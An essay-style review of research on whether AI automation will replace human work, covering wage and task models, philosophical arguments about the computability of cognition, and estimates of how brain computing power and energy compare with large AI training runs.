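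The machines in this story take over existing jobs but never invent anything. If they could also do research, they might discover medicines that work better than chanting, and full automation would then produce new goods as well as cheap pots. The comparison is therefore an argument against machines that only imitate present tasks, but not against the systems that Barnett and colleagues have in mind, which would also automate invention.

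Brynjolfsson describes three groups with reasons to favour automation, including researchers and managers. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the tasks are possible and useful. Managers find that wages are the largest item in almost every company's budget, and that testing a machine on one known task is easier than redesigning a business. Brynjolfsson says Jeff Bezos would have cut costs a little by putting robot cashiers into ordinary bookshops. Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

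Legislators are the third group. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit, the government collects far less in total from one with no employees than from one with a thousand. Brynjolfsson would correct this through taxes and training, without slowing the technology. His tax example is also a good reply to Mechanize, because it shows that legislators created some of the pressure to automate and could remove that part, though they couldn't remove the saving in wages.

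### When automating one person helps another

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, doubt that it helps to tell engineers to augment people instead of automating tasks. They think the effect on inequality depends mostly on whose task the machine takes over. If the task required a rare and well-paid skill, people who lack that skill can do work that was closed to them.

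London taxi drivers have had to pass a test of the city's streets since 1865, and most studied for three or four years. Today a phone gives anyone the same directions free. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but almost anyone with a car can now carry passengers. Agrawal and colleagues compare about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in the United States in 2018 with more than ten times as many people driving for Uber. These counts don't measure the new drivers' hours or living standards.

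A simple model shows when this good result occurs. A firm makes a product that requires two tasks, and only specialists can do the first one well. Suppose there are 100 specialists and 200 other workers. A specialist doing both tasks makes one unit a day, and anyone can earn the equivalent of 0.6 units a day elsewhere. The firm hires only the specialists, who together make 100 units a day and earn the equivalent of 60 to 100 units, depending on how well they bargain.

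Now an AI system takes over the specialist task and costs 0.3 units for each unit produced. Splitting the job between person and machine wastes some effort, but each worker can spend the whole day on the second task and produce 1.2 units. Together the 300 workers make 360 units. The AI costs 108, which leaves 252, or 0.84 for each worker if they receive all of it. The 200 others are better off than before, and any specialist who used to earn more than 0.84 is worse off.

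The result depends on there being other workers for the AI to help. With only the 100 specialists, using the AI would leave 84 units instead of 100. The firm might never install it, but could still use the threat to push wages down, which is the Turing Trap. The result also depends on the price of the AI. If its owner charged 0.5 units instead of 0.3, each worker would be left with 0.6, and the whole gain would go to the owner and to running the system. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI owners may have enough market power to do this.

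Technologies that engineers describe as augmentation can also widen inequality. According to Agrawal and colleagues, computers and the internet did things people couldn't do, and raised the earnings of educated workers while reducing middle-wage jobs in bookkeeping and clerical work. They chose their own examples and leave open whether AI will follow the more hopeful pattern. It also lasts only while the second task needs a person, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities.

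### Displacement, new tasks and the last human step

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, to which new ones can be added. Each task is done by people or by capital such as machines. In their framework, when a machine takes over a task, a displacement effect always lowers workers' share of income and may lower the demand for labour. Creating a new task for people has a reinstatement effect, which always raises both. Automation also makes production cheaper, which can increase demand for the tasks that people still do.

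Suppose that ten tasks each account for a tenth of an economy's income, and people do seven of them. Workers then receive 70 out of every 100 units of income. If a machine takes over one of their tasks, their share drops to 60 per cent. Total wages fall to 66 units if automation raises output by 10 per cent, but rise to 72 if it raises output by 20 per cent. If two equally valuable new tasks then appear and people do both, workers would have eight of the twelve tasks and 67 per cent of income.

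This framework does not guarantee that new tasks will appear as fast as automation removes old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to slower productivity growth, weaker creation of new tasks for workers, and faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing. Past recoveries are a reason for hope, but displaced workers do not always get the new tasks.

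Automating most of a job can raise output greatly even when a person still does one step. If a job has ten one-hour steps and nine become 100 times faster, those nine take 0.09 hours in total and the whole job takes 1.09 hours. One worker can then finish about 9.2 times as many jobs as before, and spends 92 per cent of the time on a step that used to take 10 per cent. Even if the nine steps took no time, the gain would be only tenfold, because the human step still takes an hour. If a machine also did that step 100 times faster, the job would take six minutes and output would be 100 times the original.

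Until then, employment depends on how much work customers want. An office with 100 workers would need only about 11 if customers wanted the same amount of work, but all 100 if they wanted 9.2 times as much. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) says that demand for many professional services probably rises as prices fall, but he doubts that firms would sue one another twice as often if legal services cost half as much.

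Tawil also points out that a system that is right 99 per cent of the time may still need someone to check all its work. If a person spent ten minutes checking each of the nine fast steps, the job would take 2.59 hours, and the speedup would fall from 9.2 times to 3.9 times. Checking, and tasks that are hard to separate from one another, could keep people in many jobs for a long time. They don't rule out an end to human work, though, because machines may become reliable enough to need less checking.

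### Wages when no step needs a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what would happen if people could do no step of work that machines couldn't. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, including physical work done through computer-controlled machines. AGI in this sense would make it possible to automate everything, though doing so may not be worthwhile.

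Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size without limiting growth. He assumes that computing power will grow without limit, and proves that machines will eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did an essential task, its quantity would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and the task would become so valuable that it would be worth using computers to do it.

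This answers the argument from trade theory that people could always specialise in whatever they do relatively best. Such specialisation would limit one essential part of the economy to what people could produce, so machines would do that work too, though people might still do it alongside them.

If all work is essential and all workers have the same skill, Restrepo's result reduces to a short formula:

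Y = A(Q + hL)

Here Y is output, Q is the amount of computing available, L is the number of workers, h is the computing needed to replace one worker, and A is what a unit of computing produces. Each worker earns Ah, the value of the computing saved by employing them. If it takes $30 of computing to replace an hour of an accountant's work, no employer will pay the accountant more than $30 an hour. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because computing always has other uses.

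Workers' share of income is hL/(Q + hL). The share is half when machines provide as much effective work as people do, and 1 per cent when they provide 99 times as much, although each worker's wage is the same in both cases. As computing grows without limit, the share approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the people who own the computers.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market must pay them at least that much as a group. He admits that the proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because the automated economy could outbid the zone for them. The proof also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose even if others gained more.

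Thompson and colleagues think the benefit to workers is much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Thompson and colleagues note that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also warn that AI owners might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they contribute. This matches Brynjolfsson's trap, but Restrepo's model can't test it because he assumes a competitive market.

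Restrepo expects the transition to this economy to be gradual if computing is scarce, as it becomes worth automating one task after another. If computing is plentiful but know-how is lacking, a task could be automated as soon as someone discovers how. Workers who do the last human step of a process, such as the tenth step in the earlier example, might earn a large premium until that discovery, then see their wages drop suddenly.

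### Work that people want from people

Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may never be worth automating, because society will have better uses for its computers, such as mastering fusion energy. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". In his model, though, people keep this work because their wages are too low to justify using a machine, and those wages cannot rise above the cost of automation.

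Thompson and colleagues give sports as an exception to this rule. Fans value human struggle and achievement, so they would not accept a computer as a substitute for an athlete. Chess supports the point, since programs have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still follow human champions.

Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for the absence of a "human touch". He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a system with the skills of the world's best was available at any hour, or would keep a sick child from a better machine doctor. This is persuasive for medicine, because a patient mainly wants to get well. But no amount of computing can replace the runner for someone who wants to watch a person run, so Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply to runners. The economy can still grow without more runners, as Thompson and colleagues show, so this exception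 wouldn't stop most income from going to the owners of computers.

Tawil describes optimists who expect people to spend their extra income on therapists, trainers, hospitality and handmade goods. If demand for these grows faster than productivity, they could come to dominate the economy. But such work may not employ everyone. In sport, for example, a few stars attract most of the audience. Workers also need customers with money, and if nearly all income goes to the owners of computers and governments don't redistribute it, everyone else will depend on what those owners want to buy.

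### Whether the end of work is worth wanting

Barnett and colleagues want full automation to come sooner because they expect it to bring vast material wealth, cures that greatly lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. These benefits would be enormous, and if the group is right, delay would harm people who are ill now.

But most of those benefits would come from automating research, medicine and essential production. According to Restrepo, an economy can keep growing once machines do the bottleneck work, even if people still do the rest. The argument from abundance therefore supports automating drug discovery but gives little reason to automate musicians. Barnett and colleagues could reply that people would still be free to make music, but they would then be defending less than full automation.

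Some people would lose more than wages under full automation. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in an AGI world "we would not be missed". Work has given people evidence that others need them. Thompson and colleagues add that, as people's basic needs are met, they may look to work for creative expression and learning, which a measure of output can leave out. But plenty of jobs are dangerous or dull and offer little chance to create or learn. Friends and parents are missed for reasons unrelated to their output, and people with enough money could still paint or study without pay.

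Having enough money is the difficult part. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Either could make the end of necessary work good for most people. But if Brynjolfsson is right about bargaining power, workers would need to secure one of these arrangements while employers still needed their labour, because they would have much less to bargain with afterwards.

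### Intended, inevitable or desirable

Brynjolfsson cites two AI pioneers whose statements offer the best support here for the claim that replacement is intended. Ed Feigenbaum argued that creating human-like intelligence is the "manifest destiny" of computer science. Nils Nilsson wrote that human-level AI would mean machines could do most paid tasks, and he called for a focused effort to build it. These statements show what some leading researchers wanted, but managers who install machines to save wages may not share that goal.

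The competition argument supports the claim that machines will probably take over tasks where they are cheaper and customers care only about the result, unless governments intervene together. It doesn't establish that machines will take over everything. Restrepo's paper doesn't establish this either, because he assumes AGI and unlimited computing and works out what would follow.

Whether replacement is desirable depends on the task and on who receives the income. Agrawal and colleagues give good reasons to automate skills whose scarcity keeps other people out of well-paid work, and the hope of new cures is a good reason to automate research. Neither justifies making every worker unnecessary, and Brynjolfsson's argument about power is a strong reason not to do so before people have a secure claim on what the machines produce.

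## Whether human cognition can be programmed at all

Restrepo's forecast about wages assumes that computers can do every valuable kind of work. Some philosophers and mathematicians disagree because they think human thought includes something that no program can reproduce, however fast the computer. If they are right, competition between firms can lead them to automate only the work that doesn't require this part of human thought.

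### From following rules to thinking

In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently defined what it means to calculate by following exact rules. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine (an imaginary machine with a tape) can calculate anything a person could calculate this way with unlimited time and paper. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "following exact rules" is an everyday idea rather than a mathematical one. Mathematicians accept it largely because the other definitions they tried, including Church's, turned out to be equivalent to Turing's.

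The thesis covers people who are following rules, so it doesn't settle whether a computer could do what a poet or a nurse does. Concluding that it could requires a further claim, that the brain's activity in thinking is computable. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) counts an aspect of cognition as computable if someone can write a program whose responses match a person's. He doesn't require the program to reproduce the chemistry of neurons, which he regards as merely the brain's way of carrying out the computation.

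The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. On this principle, it can simulate the brain. Deutsch meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. An ordinary computer can still calculate their behaviour to any desired accuracy, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Both points are correct, but the difficulty of measuring a brain doesn't show that a computer couldn't run the simulation. Landgrebe and Smith say they don't claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. A machine also doesn't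 have to copy a brain to match its results, as Turing recognised in 1948.

### What a missing proof is worth

Rapaport argues that because computability is a mathematical idea, only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of cognition is uncomputable. The model for such a proof is the halting problem, which shows that no program can correctly report, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own text and then does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist.

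No argument against computing cognition is as generally accepted as this one. Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI won't succeed.

That conclusion seems correct, but it only weakly supports his further view that intelligence probably is computable. To prove that human cognition is uncomputable, someone would first have to define it mathematically, and nobody has. We should therefore expect no proof even if it is uncomputable. Similarly, most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some puzzles are slow to solve even though their answers are quick to check), despite more than fifty years of failing to prove it. The mental tasks that programs already do, from proving theorems to recognising faces, are better evidence for his view, but some remaining ability may still be uncomputable.

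### Gödel's theorem and fallible mathematicians

The best-known attempt at a mathematical proof relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas set out the argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Suppose a machine could prove exactly those statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician could prove.
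2. The machine's program then amounts to a fixed set of axioms and rules, which logicians call a formal system.
3. For any formal system with enough arithmetic in it, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that means, in effect, "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, so that it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
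5. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning works against any machine.

Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows for human thought to be computation, but only of a kind that no Turing machine can carry out.

The difficulty is in the fourth step. Gödel proved only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent. She might be confident of this for a short list of simple axioms, but this system is supposed to include everything she could ever be persuaded of. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, one of the most careful logicians of his time, built arithmetic on a set of axioms in which Bertrand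 Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

Turing had answered this kind of argument in a 1947 lecture to London mathematicians, fourteen years before Lucas published. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Mathematicians make blunders when they try out new methods, and their colleagues overlook these and give them another chance. Turing asked for the same fair play for machines. He accepted the theorems about what infallible machines cannot do, but denied that a machine has to be infallible to match a person. His reply removes the assumption, in the argument above, that the machine is consistent. Without that assumption, nothing follows about whether G is true or whether the machine can prove it.

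Penrose replied that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, so the argument should be about what they would accept after enough reflection. But a machine can also check its work, and nobody has shown that human reflection would end in a system free of contradictions, let alone that we could know it had. Even if Penrose were right, he would have found a difference between people and machines in only one area of mathematics. A machine that could not recognise that its own Gödel sentence is true might still keep accounts and design bridges as well as anyone.

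### Searle's Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose a reply based only on the characters' shapes. His answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running those rules as a program would do only what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

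Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper, not to the man alone. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, and still not know what any character meant. Rapaport considers when simulating something amounts to doing it. He says a program that writes music in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is any good, whereas a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. The dispute is over whether a program that simulates understanding really understands, or only models understanding as it would model a storm.

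Whether or not Searle is right, the Chinese Room sets no limit on how well a computer can perform, because he assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Someone who expects computers to give worse answers because they lack understanding needs another argument. Searle's conclusion bears on whether a machine has a mind, and perhaps on how we ought to treat it. It doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by how well systems do paid work.

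### Skills that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, did doubt that machines would perform well. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that skilled people don't follow rules that anyone could write down. A beginner at chess or driving uses rules, whereas an expert sees what the situation calls for and responds. If Dreyfus was right, the Dartmouth conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely is false, and programmers can't write out an expert's skill as rules.

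Rapaport defends AI, but one of his examples fits this view. He turns left in a car without thinking, and thinking about it might make him do it worse. To teach his son, he had to watch himself and put the turn into words: signal, slow down, turn, speed up. His son followed these steps until he too could turn without thinking. The steps leave out nearly everything a driver has to get right, such as how far to move the wheel and whether the oncoming van is slowing.

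Neural networks considerably weaken the objection, because they learn a skill from examples, so nobody has to write down its rules. Rapaport thinks they model this kind of tacit knowledge better than older programs built from explicit rules. A trained network still runs on exact rules, but those rules describe how to add and multiply numbers, not how to drive. So even if people can't state the rules of a skill, a machine that follows rules may still be able to learn it.

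Dreyfus had another worry, which applies even to machines that learn from examples. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and he thought a machine without a human body and human needs would generalise in ways that people find irrelevant. If so, trained systems should go wrong in unfamiliar situations that a person would handle easily. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments rather than philosophical argument.

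### Whether machines can learn human behaviour from data

Suppose a conversation can have at most 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30. There are about 10<sup>1477</sup> possible conversations of full length. A table with a sensible reply for every point in every conversation would let a machine talk as well as a person within that limit. Every finite table is computable, so such a machine is possible in principle. But the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, far too few to store the table. The practical question is whether a compact program could do the same job, and whether anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

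Mathematicians proved around 1989 that a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this does not show that training would find the right settings.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that finding such a program is intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic computer to finish. For example, a laptop can use the better procedure to plan a delivery route for 25 towns, but 100 towns would take about 10<sup>34</sup> steps. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but they deny that anyone can build a human-like system in practice. They call any AI system that appears in the near future a "decoy"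 at best.

Their formal problem is called AI-by-Learning. An engineer has a source of data, D, from which she can draw examples. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. She must find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a human-like behaviour more often than chance would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A picks a human-like behaviour in a situation drawn from D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. A random choice therefore succeeds with probability |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B|. The program has to beat that rate by ε(n), where n is the size of the situation's description. This margin can be small, but it must stay above some fixed power of 1/n, such as 1/n<sup>2</sup>. The engineer's method may also fail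 on most attempts, as long as its chance of success stays above a similar lower bound.

These terms are generous because the program only has to do slightly better than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n at 100 and a margin of 1/n<sup>2</sup>, the program needs to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if even this task is intractable, building a real human-like system must be at least as hard.

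Their proof connects AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a source produces strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to tell which. Under standard but unproven assumptions related to P ≠ NP, no method can solve this problem quickly. An engineer with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could run it on the strings and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if the assumptions hold, no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

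Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a serious gap in this reasoning. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a source of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any source whose examples a computer can generate quickly. A method that learns from human behaviour might still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. It would then not solve that problem, and the contradiction would disappear.

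Human behaviour is a particular kind of data. People playing chess mostly make legal moves, and people writing English rarely produce random letters. By contrast, an engineer can generate data with a cryptographic function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no known method can practically learn to undo it. The proof shows that some sources of data are too hard to learn from, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

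Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, although networks have done this since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. His objection also undermines the claim that the real problem must be at least as hard as the formal one. Van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's task easier in some ways, but they may have made it harder by allowing any source of data.

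One possible defence of the theorem is that people can carry out any algorithm, so some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as the hardest data. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data includes their intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable, and he leaves open whether someone could repair the theorem.

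Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, described a talk in which van Rooij presented a more guarded version of the result, that learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers often make such assumptions. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design especially suited to pictures. Guerzhoy argues that any repaired proof would have to deal with such design choices.

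*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that came out after he first posted his objection, van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem without answering him. They predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, but allow in a footnote that AI systems may imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks". This is a large concession about jobs, since employers have spent two centuries dividing work into such tasks.

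Guerzhoy has also used evolution as an argument against intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures were intractable, either they appeared through an extraordinarily unlikely accident or P = NP. This is a good reason to doubt that every route to human-level intelligence is blocked. It is a weaker answer to van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from records of human behaviour, while evolution used a different process that had billions of years and a whole planet.

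### Learning from a past that does not repeat

Landgrebe and Smith have a different reason for thinking that machines can't learn to be intelligent. They argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one path through time need not match the average over all possible paths. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. On average, the money grows by 5 per cent a round, so after 100 rounds a large enough crowd who started with £100 each would have about £13,000 on average, because a few of them would have won enormous sums. But a gambler who wins exactly half her rounds loses about 5 per cent a round and ends with 52 pence.

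The usual mathematical guarantee that a trained system will keep working depends on new cases coming from the same source as the training data, so it fails if the world keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no data sample could be adequate for learning human intelligence.

Learning may still succeed without a guarantee, however. People have no guarantee either, and they learn from a past that never quite repeats itself. The same reply applies to the further objection that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one path and could not predict an open environment, since a person also follows only one path. A machine that coped with surprises as well as people do would be at human level, even though it could not predict the future.

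### Why possibility gives no date

If Rapaport is right that some program would match a person at every mental task, programmers might find it next year or not for ten thousand years. Turing's 1936 description of his universal machine already implied that a computer could run any chess program anyone might write. Nobody could have worked out from the theory that it would take 61 years for a computer to beat the world champion in a match.

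According to Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016), David Chapman, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, proved that no feasible, general method could let a robot plan for every contingency. He thought human-level AI might be possible in principle, but had little hope that any approach then available would achieve it.

We also can't predict how long people's jobs will last from arguments that human-level AI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI will never come, yet they call language models very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves it possible. To estimate how many years away a human-level machine is, someone has to choose a quantity that changes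 over time, such as computing power or training data, and work out how much of it the machine would need.

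## How today's machines compare with the brain in computing power, energy and learning data

Researchers have most often compared machines with the brain by computing power, because engineers know it for every machine and can try to estimate it for a brain. Turing began with memory in his 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, probably the first attempt at such a comparison. He guessed that a human brain stores about 10<sup>10</sup> binary digits, a little over a gigabyte, which is less than a cheap phone holds today. He thought people used most of this memory to remember what they had seen and in other "comparatively wasteful" ways, so he hoped to make progress on a narrow subject such as chess with only a few million digits.

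Turing didn't explain where his figure came from. Later researchers derived theirs step by step. Most of them estimated speed, usually in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) that a computer does each second.

### Scaling up from the eye

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina better than most of the nervous system, and robots with cameras already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million patches of the scene ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 10<sup>9</sup>, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large,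 so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. He also allowed one byte of memory for each of 10<sup>14</sup> connections between neurons, which made his estimate of the brain's memory about 80,000 times Turing's guess.

The answer depends on how one measures size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he earlier scaled up the same retina figure by number of neurons and got only 10<sup>13</sup>.

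The retina also does things beyond finding edges, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Scaling those figures up to the whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. This could be an overestimate, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

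### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods of estimating that power after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He relied most on counting the signals that brain cells send one another. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre whose branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Carlsmith assumed that events inside a cell affect what a person can do only if they change the signals the cell sends, so a model could reproduce the signals and leave out most of the chemistry.

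He gave the arithmetic in a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020):

- The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
- An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> spikes reach synapses each second.
- Working out the effect of one spike at one synapse takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.

Multiplying these gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, a range of four powers of ten. Two of these come from uncertainty about the number of synapses and the firing rate, and the other two from uncertainty about how much detail a model of each spike needs. Working out whether each neuron fires also takes computation, but Carlsmith's estimate for that covers the same range, and he thought learning would probably fit within it as well.

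The true requirement could lie outside the range. One research group's detailed network model of a single neuron would imply about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. The requirement could also be lower, because many neurons may duplicate one another's work and a model might not need all of them. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

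Carlsmith checked this estimate against human vision. A good image-recognition network used about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed would take about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. If the network would need 100 times more computing to match a person's ability, and the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain, then the whole brain is equivalent to between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith called his numbers for those two assumptions "very made-up", so the agreement supports the estimate only weakly.

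Physics sets a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match a brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. Ordinary computers erase bits as they calculate, and an ideal one running on the same power could do about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at low precision. The limit isn't strict, because a brain might calculate in a way that erases very few bits, but Carlsmith put the chance that matching a brain takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

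Critics object that measuring neurons in FLOP makes no sense because neurons don't do decimal arithmetic. Carlsmith replies that someone studying a steel bridge can still work out how many bricks would be enough to do the same job, even without knowing whether a cleverer design would need fewer. In the same way, researchers can estimate how many FLOP would be enough to match the brain without knowing the minimum.

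It is hard to estimate the brain's computing power from its neurons because neuroscientists often don't know what the neurons are doing. Carlsmith describes how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and change anything in the chip, and they found interesting patterns, but the methods didn't reveal how it processed information. Expert estimates for the brain therefore differ by large factors. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for the cortex alone, while the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber offered an upper limit that works out at 10<sup>20</sup> for each brain.

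### Thirty years of thought and one training run

All these figures are for running a brain-like system, and training a system takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took a billion times as much. To compare a machine's training with a brain's learning, we need the total computing a brain does while it grows up and gains experience.

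At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in thirty years (about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or about 500 times as much, to train Grok 4, a language model it released in 2025.

| Assumed speed of the brain | Total over thirty years | Grok 4's training compared with that total |
|---|---|---|
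| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 50,000 times as much |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 500 times as much |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 5 times as much |

So xAI used more computation than a thirty-year-old's brain has done, even at the top of Carlsmith's range. The two totals would be equal if the brain ran at 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Some estimates based on the retina are higher, and at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s the brain would have done 200 times as much computation as xAI's computers.

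As of July 2026, Grok 4's training run was still the largest for which Epoch AI had an estimate, though companies publish little about their newest models and a larger run may well have taken place. Epoch found that the computing used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and it projected that there would be about 30 models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027. Newer models don't always take more computing, however, and OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5.

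The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because Epoch AI had to rely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Epoch AI's training figures also cover only the final run that produces a model, not the experiments a company does beforehand. Epoch AI thinks those experiments probably made the total for developing GPT-5 larger than for GPT-4.5.

### Twenty watts and three hundred gigawatt-hours

xAI trained Grok 4 on H100s, chips made by Nvidia for AI work. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, and draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. Newer chips are faster but draw more power. A data centre also needs power for networking, cooling and other equipment, and with Epoch AI's allowances for these, one with 100,000 H100s would draw about 170 megawatts at full load. The same power would run 8.5 million brains.

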